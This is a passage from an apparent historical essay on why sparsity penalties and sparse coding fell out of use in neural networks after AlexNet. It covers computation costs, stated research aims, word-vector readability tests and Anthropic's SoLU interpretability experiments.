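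Raising the threshold does not replace sparse coding. Requiring an inner product above 0.6 would set the second unit to zero in this example, but it would also set both units to zero for a fainter input of (0.5, 0), whose inner products are 0.5 and 0.3. Sparse coding gives (0.4, 0) for that input.

### Counting multiplications

AlexNet's first layer is a realistic example for counting multiplications. It has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three color channels, or 363 values. Matching one patch against all the filters takes 363 × 96 = 34,848 multiplications. Sparse coding with 96 patterns of the same size needs the same number for its first step.

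Each later step needs Wᵀ(x − Wh), which equals Wᵀx − WᵀWh. The first step already computed Wᵀx, and WᵀW is the same for every patch, so a program can compute it once and store it. A later step then takes 96 × 96 = 9,216 multiplications, instead of the 69,696 needed to compute the reconstruction Wh and match the remainder x − Wh against every pattern.

| Calculation for one patch | Multiplications | Relative to one pass |
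|---|---|---|
| One pass, as in a ReLU layer | 34,848 | 1 |
| One pass and 50 more steps, with stored overlaps | 495,648 | 14 |
| The same, skipping zeros, with 10 active units on average | 82,848 | 2.4 |
| One pass and 50 more steps, without stored overlaps | 3,519,648 | 101 |

Fifty steps is plausible, because Gregor and LeCun write that even an accelerated version of the algorithm may need several dozen to produce accurate codes.

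The factor of 14 is low for sparse coding because this dictionary has fewer patterns than a patch has values, and researchers usually wanted more. With m patterns and n values, the second row of the table comes to 1 + 50m/n times the computation of one pass. The dictionaries of Coates and Ng had 1,600 patterns for patches of 108 values, so storing the overlaps would not save time. Without stored overlaps, 50 steps would take about 100 times as much computation as one pass.

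AlexNet took five to six days to train. If every layer had needed 14 times as much computation, training would have taken ten to twelve weeks. Using sparse coding only in the first layer would have added much less. Based on its layer sizes, AlexNet needs roughly 0.7 billion multiplications per image, including about 0.1 billion for the first layer, which it applies at 3,025 positions. Adding fifty sparse coding steps there would bring the total to about 2.1 billion. If the rest of the training calculation grew in proportion, training would have taken two to three weeks.

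These rough figures suggest that the loop made training much slower but still feasible. A team might have accepted two or three weeks of training for a large gain in accuracy, but the experiments on sparse optimization at test time gave little reason to expect such a gain when labels were plentiful.

### Timings from the period

Six years before AlexNet, Lee, Battle and colleagues argued in *Efficient sparse coding algorithms* (2006) that slow computation had held back the development of sparse coding, and they designed a faster solver. It guesses which activations are positive, negative or zero, solves the much easier problem that remains, and corrects the guess if necessary. It coded 100 image patches with a dictionary of 512 patterns in 2.2 seconds, compared with 388 seconds for a general-purpose solver. Combined with a better method for updating the dictionary, it learned from 1,000 patches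 in 4.3 minutes, while the slowest combination they tested took 3.6 hours.

Better algorithms alone made coding about 180 times faster and dictionary learning about 50 times faster than the slowest methods in these tests. But coding 100 patches still took 2.2 seconds, or 22 milliseconds per patch. At that rate, an image with 3,000 patches would take about a minute.

Several groups timed exact sparse coding against a faster encoder:

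| Comparison | Faster encoder | Time for exact coding, relative to the faster encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gregor and LeCun, whole digits, 784 patterns | One pass | 4.6 times |
| Gregor and LeCun, 25 patches per digit, 256 patterns | One pass | 37 times |
| Coates and Ng, photographs of toys (NORB) | Soft threshold | over 7 times |
| Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, small patches, 64 patterns | Trained one-pass encoder | over 100 times |

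The fourth row comes from *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, 2008), which compares an encoder with the solver of Lee and colleagues. The encoder was more than 800 times faster at the level of sparsity that gave the best recognition.

The ratios vary so much partly because the solvers differ. Gregor and LeCun used coordinate descent, which changes one activation at a time, always the one that would change most. Each change takes only about as many multiplications as there are patterns. Coates and Ng timed whole systems, including the parts that both systems share, which makes the ratio smaller. Their sparse coding system ran for over seven hours on 40 processor cores, and the soft-threshold system ran for one hour.

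A fast encoder could also improve accuracy indirectly. Coates and Ng used some of the time they saved for a dictionary of 6,000 patterns, which gave them their best CIFAR-10 result. In practice, researchers were choosing between sparse coding with a small dictionary and thresholding with a large one, so comparing the two methods at equal dictionary size makes sparse coding look somewhat better than it was.

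GPUs sped up sparse coding, but it remained much slower than training a restricted Boltzmann machine. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) ran both on the same graphics card. A Boltzmann machine with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 hidden units took 184 seconds to learn from a million examples, or 0.18 milliseconds per example. Sparse coding with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 patterns took 37 to 56 seconds for only 5,000 examples, or 7 to 11 milliseconds per example. It was therefore 40 to 60 times slower per example, even with a quarter as many hidden units.

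### Encoders trained to avoid the loop

One way to reduce this computation was predictive sparse decomposition, which trains an encoder alongside the dictionary. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues' encoder gave slightly better recognition than exact codes on Caltech-101, and its codes changed less from one video frame to the next. Training still required a minimization for every patch.

The minimization that remained during training was optional. If the term that ties the optimized code to the encoder's prediction has infinite weight, the two must be equal, and the method becomes a sparse autoencoder that needs no minimization to find the code. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found that this version was very fast and learned good features as long as the code was not much larger than the input. For much larger codes, keeping the minimization gave better features.

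Gregor and LeCun shortened the loop. Their learned iterative thresholding runs a fixed number of steps, such as one or three, and trains the matrices in those steps to approximate the exact codes. With 100 patterns, one trained step was as accurate as 18 steps of the accelerated algorithm, and with 400 patterns, it was as accurate as 35. They trained a shortened version of coordinate descent in the same way and tested it on patches of MNIST digits. Ten trained steps took about twice as much computation as one pass and gave a classification error of 1.42%. Exact codes gave 1.33% but took 37 times as much computation as one pass, and a trained encoder without extra steps gave 1.66%. Gregor and LeCun consider differences below 0.1 points insignificant, so the limited competition between patterns in ten steps gave almost all the benefit of the full optimization.

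Others sped up coding by reorganizing the dictionary. *Fast approximations to structured sparse coding and applications to object classification* (2012) describes the coding step as a barrier to real-time use. Its system divides the dictionary into groups and quickly finds the right group for each input. The system was fast enough to recognize objects in real time, with nearly the best accuracy then available.

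Researchers approximated sparse codes for smoothness as well as speed. An exact code can change abruptly as the input changes, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an obstacle to training a sparse coding stage jointly with the layers after it. A learned encoder is smooth enough to pass the error signal back. Abrupt changes mattered little when labels were used to train only a final classifier, but they were a serious drawback for a network like AlexNet, where labels are used to train every layer.

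By 2010, researchers who wanted to avoid the loop could choose among several substitutes that kept a sparsity objective. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) points out that most sparse autoencoders that researchers now use to interpret large networks also have shallow encoders. It links this choice to the assumption that a simple encoder can read a network's concepts directly, rather than to computing time.

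### The cost of the penalty alone

An L1 penalty on the activations of a feedforward network adds very little computation. In a layer the size of AlexNet's first, the forward pass sums 96 activations at each position, and the backward pass adds a constant to the error signal of every active unit. This takes fewer than 200 additions per position, compared with about 70,000 multiplications for the forward pass and the weight updates. The penalty applies only during training, so the finished network runs as fast as one trained without it.

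Penalties on average activity can require somewhat more computation. The penalty can't influence the weights until the average over the training set is known, and computing that average may take an extra forward pass through the data. Estimating it from recent examples avoids most of the extra work.

Raina and colleagues timed restricted Boltzmann machines that had a sparsity penalty, and they report that the penalty and one other change to the standard model did not significantly affect running times. So although computing time explains the decline of iterative sparse coding fairly well, it can't explain why researchers stopped adding sparsity penalties to networks that didn't need iterative inference.

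### Tuning, training stages and scattered zeros

Choosing a penalty's coefficient usually means training the network several times. Trying five values on AlexNet would have occupied its two GPUs for 25 to 30 days. A researcher could narrow the range on a smaller network first, and the flat stretch in Glorot and colleagues' MNIST results suggests that a rough guess would often have been enough.

The need for tuning was not unique to the sparsity penalty. Coates and Ng chose among five penalty strengths for sparse coding and four thresholds for the simple encoder, so replacing the optimization still left a setting to tune. Dropout and weight decay also have settings to choose.

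Full sparse coding was more troublesome. Rigamonti and colleagues needed one coefficient for learning the filters and a much smaller one for encoding images. The exact value of the first mattered little on CIFAR-10, where values from 0.01 to 3 led to nearly the same filters. But the optimization was very sensitive to the sizes of the gradient steps, which they had to set separately for the filters and the codes. They also tried matching pursuit as the solver, but it was too slow to run on the larger Caltech-101 images.

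Separate training stages also took time, though this was less of an obstacle by 2012. Raina and colleagues had cut the training of a four-layer deep belief network (a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines) from several weeks to about a day by moving it to a GPU. Their network had 100 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. The comparison is loose because a convolutional network uses each filter weight at many positions and so does more computation per weight. Still, a team with a good graphics card could now train an unsupervised stage. The extra stage then mostly took up the researchers' own time, because it needed its own objective, code and settings.

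Sparsity might have made up for some of this extra computation if zeros had made networks faster. A program can save a lot of work by skipping multiplications by zero, as the third row of the multiplication count shows. These savings were hard to get on GPUs, which run thousands of small calculations at once and work best when neighboring calculations read neighboring places in memory. The zeros in a sparse code are scattered and fall in different places for every image, so skipping them makes the memory reads irregular.

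The sparse coding times that Raina and colleagues measured for 5,000 examples fit this picture:

| Share of activations that are nonzero | Dual-core processor | GPU | GPU advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 854 seconds | 55.8 seconds | 15.3 times |
| 6% | 375 seconds | 41.5 seconds | 9.0 times |
| 3% | 191 seconds | 37.0 seconds | 5.2 times |

Reducing nonzero activations from 10% to 3% made sparse coding 4.5 times faster on the CPU but only 1.5 times faster on the GPU. The two ran different algorithms, so the hardware was not the only cause of the difference. The CPU's solver worked mainly on the active units, while the GPU's updated all units in parallel. Raina and colleagues chose the parallel method because it suited the GPU better, even though it did work that a sparse code makes unnecessary. An ordinary neural network layer on a GPU also multiplied by zeros instead of skipping them,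 so in 2012 a sparser network usually ran no faster on the GPUs that had made AlexNet practical. Researchers later found ways to use zeros to speed up language models.

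## What researchers said sparsity was for, and why they dropped it

Researchers' reasons for dropping the sparsity penalty depended partly on why they had used it. Classifying seven more MNIST digits correctly is a disappointing gain if the goal is accuracy, but the size of that gain hardly matters if the goal is to model the brain or to get features that people can understand.

### Explaining the visual cortex

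Simple cells are neurons in V1, the first visual area of the mammalian cortex. Each responds to edges at one position and angle, and in one range of sizes. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field tried to explain why. They suspected that natural images have a sparse structure, meaning that a few patterns from a large set can describe any one image. A code that exploits this structure might then use the same patterns that simple cells respond to.

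To test the idea, they trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery, minimizing the reconstruction error plus a sparsity cost. They tried three formulas for the cost, including the L1 norm, and got similar results with all three. Nearly all the patterns became edges at particular places and angles. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide and covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 2 times and 1.5 octaves for real simple cells. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, produced patterns that mostly didn't resemble those of any known cell.

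Olshausen and Field used no labels or classifier in this experiment, and judged the result by its resemblance to the brain. They also mentioned that the code would be more efficient for later stages of processing, because its outputs depend less on one another. In *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (2004), they listed four advantages of sparse coding: it lets associative memories store more, makes structure explicit, is easier to read out at later levels, and uses less energy.

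In summer-school slides titled *Efficient Learning of Sparse Overcomplete Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006) cite the neuroscientist Peter Lennie's estimates of how much activity the cortex's energy supply can support. The cortex has about 19 billion neurons (an area of 190,000 square millimeters, a thickness of 2.5 millimeters and 40,000 neurons per cubic millimeter). Its energy supply supports about 3 billion electrical pulses per second, so the average neuron can fire only about once every six seconds. Lennie concluded that even when the visual cortex is working hard, only between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 of its neurons are active at once. This energy argument did not apply to GPUs in 2012, which usually did the same multiplications whether or not an activation was zero.

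In 2007, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng extended the approach to the next visual area in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*. They trained a sparse deep belief network with two layers. The first layer learned edges, and the second learned longer contours, corners and junctions. The researchers compared the corner features with published recordings from V2 neurons and found a good match.

AlexNet could not make this kind of work obsolete, because a network can classify photographs well without working like the cortex. Many engineers, however, had cited the brain as indirect evidence, reasoning that if biological vision is sparse and works well, sparsity might help a computer too. Glorot and colleagues presented their ReLU networks partly as a way to narrow the gap between machine learning and neuroscience, and noted that ordinary networks would not be as sparse as the brain without something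 like an L1 penalty. Analogy with the brain is a sensible guide when nobody knows what works, but it lost much of its force once a network without such a penalty had beaten everything else.

### Better features for a classifier

Ng gave a more practical motive in his lecture notes. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of researchers had spent years designing features by hand for vision, sound and text, and he wanted an algorithm to learn them instead. Ranzato and colleagues similarly wrote in their 2007 work on deep belief networks that unsupervised learning aims to discover structure and find representations "more suitable as input to a supervised machine".

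In autoencoders, sparsity was a way to keep the network from merely copying its input. AlexNet learned its features directly from labels, so copying was not a problem.

Four years before AlexNet, LeCun, a leading advocate of unsupervised learning, was justifying it by the shortage of labels, a reason that would no longer hold wherever labels became plentiful. In *Deep Learning*, a set of slides, LeCun (2008) reported that a convolutional network trained only on labelled images got just 20% of images right on Caltech-101, with 30 training images per category. He concluded that the field needed unsupervised methods for tasks with few labels. The same slides show convolutional networks far ahead on a large collection of toy photographs, with 7.8% error compared with 43.3% for support vector machines.

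Glorot and colleagues gave the fullest list of reasons to want sparsity itself, apart from its role in unsupervised learning:

- **Disentangling.** In a dense representation, almost any change in the input changes most of the hidden activations. In a sparse one that is also robust to small changes, the same units usually stay active.
- **Variable size.** Some inputs contain more information than others. A network can use a few active units for a blank wall and many for a crowded street.
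- **Linear separability.** Spreading the data over many dimensions makes it more likely that a simple classifier can separate the categories.
- **Distributed but sparse codes.** A code can be sparse and still distinguish an enormous number of inputs.

Counting the possible codes for 1,000 units supports the last point. If exactly one unit can be active, the code distinguishes 1,000 cases. If any 20 can be active, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets, even before counting how strongly each unit responds. A dense code of on/off units allows far more, 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but 3 × 10⁴¹ is already more than enough for any image collection. Glorot and colleagues presented sparse codes as a good compromise between this richness and the other advantages.

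All four advantages concern what a representation can do for the rest of the system. Glorot and colleagues measured test error and the share of zeros, but did not test each advantage separately. Their results therefore show whether sparsity improved accuracy, but not whether it disentangled anything.

The poster for *Cardinality Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, by Swersky, Tarlow and colleagues, dates from around the time of AlexNet and gives three motives for sparse features: better classification, robustness and interpretability. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors, also co-wrote this paper, so he had put his name to the idea that sparsity makes features easier to interpret.

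The following table sorts the stated aims of eight works. Ng's entry gives the aim of the sparse autoencoder as a whole, since he did not justify the sparsity term separately.

| Work | Year | What sparsity was for | Kind of aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field | 1996 | To explain the responses of V1 cells and give later stages a more efficient code | Brain, efficiency |
| Olshausen and Field | 2004 | To store more, make structure explicit, ease read-out and save energy | Brain, efficiency |
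| Ranzato and colleagues | 2006 | To make categories separable, describe images by a few parts and resemble biological vision | Accuracy, understanding the data, brain |
| Lee, Ekanadham and Ng | 2007 | To reproduce the responses of V2 cells | Brain |
| Ng | 2011 | To learn features instead of designing them by hand | Accuracy, saving labor |
| Glorot and colleagues | 2011 | The four reasons above, and a closer match to real neurons | Accuracy, efficiency, brain |
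| Swersky and colleagues | 2012 | To improve classification, robustness and interpretability | Accuracy, understanding the network |
| Bengio and colleagues | 2012 | To build in the assumption that few factors matter for any one input, and help separate them | Accuracy across many tasks |

These eight works are not a representative sample, so counting their aims would prove little. Among them, only Swersky and colleagues clearly wanted to understand the network. Ranzato and colleagues come close when they write that sparse representations can give "a simple interpretation of the input data", but they hoped to interpret the data rather than the network. For handwritten digits, that meant describing a numeral as the sum of a few pen strokes.

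### Disentangling and readability

The strongest objection to the claim that nobody wanted interpretability is that several leading researchers wanted to disentangle the factors behind the data, which sounds like interpretability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a photograph, which depends on the light sources, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces. These factors interact in the pixels, so a shadow can change the apparent shape of an object. A disentangled representation would keep the factors separate, so that moving a light source would change some hidden activations and replacing an object would change others.

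Bengio and colleagues distinguish disentangling from invariance, which means ignoring changes that are irrelevant to a task. Lighting doesn't matter for recognizing a face, for example, but it does for estimating the time of day. Since researchers often don't know in advance which tasks a representation will serve, Bengio and colleagues recommend separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. They want to disentangle factors so that one set of features can serve many tasks, including those with few labels.

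A small example shows how sparsity could help separate the factors that vary across images. Suppose that images vary only in brightness b and size s, each measured from its usual value. One network represents an image as (b, s), and another as ((b + s)/√2, (b − s)/√2). Both codes contain the same information, but the second mixes the factors. If only the brightness is unusual, with b = 1 and s = 0, the first code is (1, 0) and the second is about (0.71, 0.71). The L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values, is 1 for the first and about 1.41 for the second, so an L1 penalty favors the code that keeps the factors apart. A penalty on the sum of squares would not distinguish them, since that sum is 1 for both.

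Sparsity separates the factors only if they are rarely unusual together. If b and s are both 1, the separated code is (1, 1) and the mixed code is (1.41, 0), so the L1 penalty favors the mixed one. Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images made by adding up a few known patterns, and it recovered the patterns. Nobody can run the same check on photographs, because their true factors are unknown.

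The example also shows why classification error is a poor measure of disentangling. A linear classifier can add or subtract the two mixed values to get b or s back, so it does equally well with either code. Researchers who scored their features with a linear classifier may therefore not have been able to tell from the results whether they had disentangled the factors.

Disentangling is also different from making a network readable to people. A network might represent lighting separately from everything else but use five numbers that a person can't interpret. A unit that responds to red cars on the left side of an image is easy to describe, although it combines color, category and position. Even if every unit had a clear meaning, a person might still not know how later layers use the units to reach a decision, or why the network makes a particular mistake. Making a trained network readable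 requires answering those questions too. Bengio and colleagues, like Olshausen and Field when they wrote of easier read-out, wanted representations that were easy for the next stage of processing to read, rather than for a person.

In their review, Bengio and colleagues list sparsity as one of ten general assumptions about the world, alongside others such as smoothness and the idea that causes change slowly over time. They also do not tie disentangling to an L1 penalty. They give several ways to build in sparsity, including an activation function that is often flat at zero, as the ReLU is. A researcher who accepted their argument for sparsity could reasonably have thought that a ReLU network already provided it, and left out the penalty without giving up the goal.

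They were also unsure how to disentangle anything in practice. They considered the right training objective an open question and thought most existing models could only add features together, which is too simple for many real factors. Adding two patterns cannot move an object to the left, for example. Disentangling was a sincere goal, but researchers had no agreed way to measure it and no method that clearly achieved it, so it gave them little reason to keep the sparsity penalty when a rival approach almost halved the error on ImageNet.

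### Learned filters as a check of quality

Researchers routinely looked at what their hidden units had learned. *Visualizing a Trained Autoencoder*, part of Stanford's online UFLDL tutorial, shows the image that most activates each of 100 hidden units, and these images show edges. Each unit computes f(w·x + b). Among all images x of length one, w·x is largest when x points in the same direction as w, so the image that most activates the unit is w/‖w‖, the unit's weights drawn as a picture.

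The tutorial then calls the features "not surprisingly, useful" for object recognition. This step from pictures to usefulness shows that clean edges were a sign that training had worked. A filter that looked like random noise suggested a bug or a badly chosen setting. Ranzato and colleagues used their pictures in much the same way. They pointed out stroke detectors in the filters trained on digits, compared the filters trained on photographs with V1 cells, and then measured success by the error on MNIST.

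Swersky and colleagues' work has the same imbalance, even though they gave interpretability as one of their motives. They compared three restricted Boltzmann machines: a plain one, one with a penalty on average activity, and a new version that allows at most k hidden units to be on at once. They measured accuracy on eight data sets and reported error rates to two decimal places. On rotated digits, the error was 14.83% for the plain machine, 13.11% with the penalty and 12.40% with the limit. The better of the two sparse machines beat the plain one on every data set, though sometimes only slightly.

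To assess interpretability, they trained the machines on the text of research papers and printed lists of words that belonged to the same hidden unit. They report that all three machines learned meaningful topics, but the plain machine's topics tended to include the most common words. This is a point in favor of sparsity, but nobody measured the size of the advantage, so readers can only judge it from the lists.

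Researchers also had no strong reason to keep a sparsity penalty for the sake of better-looking filters. AlexNet, trained only on labels and without a sparsity term, learned first-layer filters that looked just as good as the ones people had admired in sparse coding. Krizhevsky and colleagues show all 96 of them, which detect blobs of color and edges of different widths and angles.

Drawing the weights as pictures works only for the first layer, where they apply directly to pixels. In deeper layers the weights apply to the outputs of other units, and drawing them shows very little. Sparsity might have made those layers easier to interpret, but researchers could not have seen this in the pictures they usually made.

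Some researchers named interpretability as a goal, and many more liked to see features they could recognize. But they had no score for interpretability, so they could not rank methods by it as they could by error rate.

A different demand for understanding did matter in computer vision before 2012, and it counted against neural networks. In a prologue they added to the AlexNet paper in 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers wanted principles that an engineer could apply, not an explanation of what each unit in a trained network does. Krizhevsky and colleagues argue that this attitude was a mistake because learning beats hand design when there is enough data and computation. AlexNet's success made their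 argument persuasive, and probably also made it harder to defend a method on the grounds that people could understand it better.

### Word vectors, where readability had a score

Language researchers in the same years used word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words and are computed from the contexts in which each word appears in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, but the individual numbers in the usual dense vectors have no obvious meaning.

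Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) tried to change this in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, which applies sparse coding to words and allows no negative weights. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui et al., 2015) uses sparse coding to turn existing dense vectors into longer vectors that are mostly zeros.

Both groups measured readability with a test called word intrusion. The experimenter picks one position in the vectors, takes the words with the highest values there, and adds an intruder, a word with a low value in that position. People then try to find the intruder, which is obvious if the position stands for something recognizable, such as kitchen equipment, but can only be guessed if the top words have nothing in common.

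Murphy and colleagues found that people spotted the intruder much more often with their sparse vectors than with dense ones made by a standard matrix method. Faruqui and colleagues also found that people spotted it more often with sparse vectors than with the dense vectors they were made from. Their sparse vectors also did better on average in standard language tasks, so making the vectors more readable did not make them less accurate.

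Three years after AlexNet, sparsity objectives thus continued in a field where some researchers wanted readable features and could measure readability. This supports the idea that researchers' goals mattered, but the comparison is far from a controlled experiment. Sparse coding takes much less computation for words, because it needs one minimization per vocabulary word rather than one for every patch of every image. Word vectors also came from unlabeled text, so labels had not displaced unsupervised learning there. Most researchers who only wanted good performance kept using dense vectors, and sparse vectors remained a specialty for those who wanted readable features.

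### Accounts given afterwards

The review that Bengio and colleagues revised after AlexNet's win contains one of the earliest explanations of pretraining's decline by people who had championed it. They write that unsupervised pretraining had been found to have "brought little or no improvement" when researchers had large amounts of labeled data, used good starting weights and a suitable activation function, and trained for long enough. Bengio and colleagues took this as support for the view that pretraining acts as a prior, which matters less when labels are plentiful. They also wondered why nobody had made the finding earlier.

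Their list of what made AlexNet succeed has about ten entries, and they hoped future work would identify which mattered most. The absence of a sparsity penalty is not on the list. Elsewhere in the review, they still recommend building sparsity into networks as an assumption. So by 2013 these three researchers had accepted that pretraining was often unnecessary, but had not turned against sparsity.

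FastML's *Deep learning these days* gives a practitioner's version, reprinting a comment by Sander Dieleman, who won a contest to classify galaxies. Dieleman dates the pretraining era from about 2006 to the early 2010s. Pretraining had addressed overfitting and error signals that fade in deep networks. In his account, dropout solved the first problem and ReLUs the second. FastML adds that an unsupervised method finds some way of representing the data, but it may not help with the task. Neither Dieleman nor FastML mentions sparsity penalties.

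LeCun, Bengio and Hinton gave a similar account in their 2015 *Nature* overview of deep learning. Unsupervised pretraining, they wrote, had revived interest in deep networks but turned out to be necessary only for small data sets. They expected unsupervised learning to become much more important in the long run. They did not explain what had happened to sparsity penalties.

In talks in the years after AlexNet, Hinton often explained why backpropagation (the standard way to train all the layers of a network from labels) had disappointed people in the 1980s. He blamed labeled data sets that were thousands of times too small, computers that were millions of times too slow, badly chosen starting weights and the wrong activation function. The 2017 prologue repeats the first two reasons. In an epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues give much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks,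 but call the labeled images of ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". They don't mention sparsity in the prologue or the epilogue.

The textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) is the main exception to this silence. Like the other accounts, it describes unsupervised pretraining as largely abandoned, except in language processing, and it adds that having two training stages means tuning two sets of settings. But it also says that sparse coding relies on a slow iterative algorithm and that it is difficult to pass an error signal back through that algorithm. Neither drawback affects a penalty on the activations of an ordinary network. The textbook presents such penalties as one of several ways to reduce overfitting and does not say that they had failed.

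All these authors already knew the outcome, and most had helped bring it about. Their accounts are good evidence of what they had come to believe and what had become normal practice, but weaker evidence of anyone's reasons in 2012. For example, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote at the time that they expected pretraining to help, but they left this out of their tidier 2017 history. LeCun's remark about scarce labels is more convincing than the later accounts because he made it in 2008, before AlexNet's result could have influenced it.

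The lack of any mention of sparsity penalties is harder to interpret. The authors may have regarded the penalty as part of pretraining, in which case they had already explained why it disappeared. They may have thought that ReLUs and dropout served the same purpose, or that the penalty was too minor to mention. No one in these accounts describes adding a sparsity penalty to an ImageNet network, finding that it didn't help and removing it. The leading groups may have run that experiment in 2012 or 2013 without reporting it here, but it seems more likely that they never carried the penalty over to the new training method.

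## What happened when unsupervised training and interpretability returned

Unsupervised learning returned to computer vision within two years of AlexNet's win, but without a sparsity term. In *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) cut small patches out of unlabeled photographs and made many altered copies of each by shifting, rotating, rescaling and recoloring it. They treated each patch as a separate category and trained a convolutional network to recognize which patch a copy came from. Its features beat those of earlier unsupervised methods on several standard datasets, including STL-10. Because the network was a classifier and never had to reproduce its input, it didn't need the kind of penalty that stops an autoencoder from copying.

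### Prediction instead of reconstruction

Starting in 2018, unsupervised pretraining became the standard method in language processing. OpenAI's GPT learned to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Google's BERT learned to fill in the roughly 15% of words hidden in each text. Researchers then fine-tuned both models on labeled examples, a return to the old two-stage method.

Both models are transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which passes each token separately through an ordinary hidden layer.

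A model that predicts the next word can't copy the answer either, because the answer isn't in its input. BERT's task is close to that of the denoising autoencoder, which Vincent and colleagues had trained without a sparsity term in 2010. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues brought the same idea back to images by hiding 75% of each picture's patches and training a transformer to restore them.

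Explicit sparsity objectives did not return when unsupervised training did, so the success of training on labeled data can't fully explain why they stayed out of use.

A weaker version of the argument about labels still holds. Sparsity had helped most when labels were scarce, and a language model rarely lacks targets, because next-word prediction gives every token a known correct answer. A text of 20 billion tokens therefore provides about 20 billion training examples, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million labeled images. The history after 2014 fits a narrow form of the accuracy explanation, in which sparsity adds little when the training signal is plentiful. This is only weak evidence, because the absence of a sparsity penalty from GPT and BERT, as from AlexNet, doesn't show that one would have been useless.

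### Giving up exact zeros

Many language models also abandoned the ReLU. The original transformer of 2017 used it, but GPT and BERT switched to a smooth curve called GELU. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give a close approximation:

GELU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

An input of 2 becomes about 1.94, an input of −1 becomes −0.15, and an input of −3 becomes −0.02. Strongly negative inputs now give small outputs instead of zeros.

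*SparSEEty* (2026), a study of security leaks in systems that exploit sparsity, reports that in models with ReLUs or squared ReLUs, the average neuron (hidden unit) was active for between 1.48% and 25.65% of tokens, depending on the model. In models with other activation functions, the share of exact zeros was typically negligible.

When smooth activation functions such as GELU became common, researchers did not add a sparsity penalty to replace the ReLU's exact zeros. This weakens the idea that ReLUs had made the penalty redundant by supplying enough zeros themselves. If those zeros had been valuable for accuracy, researchers who gave up the ReLU should have seen accuracy fall and looked for another source of zeros. The simpler view is that exact zeros did little for accuracy, as results with softplus and leaky ReLUs had already suggested. However, GELU still shrinks many activations to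 nearly zero, so language models may have kept any benefit of approximate sparsity.

### Interpretability becomes a research goal

The interpretability explanation predicts, more specifically, that sparsity objectives should return once researchers want to understand networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, counted publications in Web of Science that use the phrase "interpretable machine learning" and found 4 from 2014 and 960 from 2024. The count exaggerates the growth in interest, because machine learning as a whole grew enormously in that decade and a new phrase can spread faster than the interest behind it. But it fits the claim that interpretability was a minor concern when the sparsity penalty disappeared.

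Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a part of the new field, try to work out what computation a trained network performs, down to individual neurons and connections. Their main obstacle is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

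A common hypothesis is that this happens because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few features are present at once. If so, an ordinary dense network resembles a compressed version of a much larger sparse one. Researchers could then train networks that don't compress their features this way, or undo the compression after ordinary training, and Anthropic tried both.

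### Anthropic's attempts to build sparsity into the model

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues replaced GELU with a function they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, and gives much larger shares to larger numbers. For four neurons with inputs 4, 1, 4 and 1, SoLU outputs about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. If all four inputs are 1, each output is only 0.25. Strong activations therefore suppress weak ones, and a feature spread thinly over many neurons shrinks. SoLU has no penalty term and rarely outputs exact zeros, but it is designed to push most activations close to zero.

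On its own, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but Elhage and colleagues estimate that a SoLU model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller. They then added a normalization step after SoLU to rescale the activations to a standard size. With that step, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

Human raters judged readability by looking at passages in which a neuron was highly active. Without knowing which model the neuron came from, they had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. Raters tested 60 neurons from each model, so the rise in the 64-layer model amounts to about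 five neurons and could easily be chance.

The normalization step makes even the larger gain doubtful. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that it amplified weak activations again, so that later layers could still use features that SoLU had shrunk to almost nothing. The raters saw only strong activations and would have missed this. In a later note, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it isn't. The version without normalization probably gives a better estimate of how much performance is lost by reducing superposition.

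Elhage and colleagues also noted that training the largest language models already cost millions of dollars, and that a less efficient design would require millions more to reach the same performance. They thought it would be hard to persuade companies to accept this, even for a dramatic gain in interpretability. So a lab with a strong interest in interpretability still judged a sparsity mechanism by its effect on performance.

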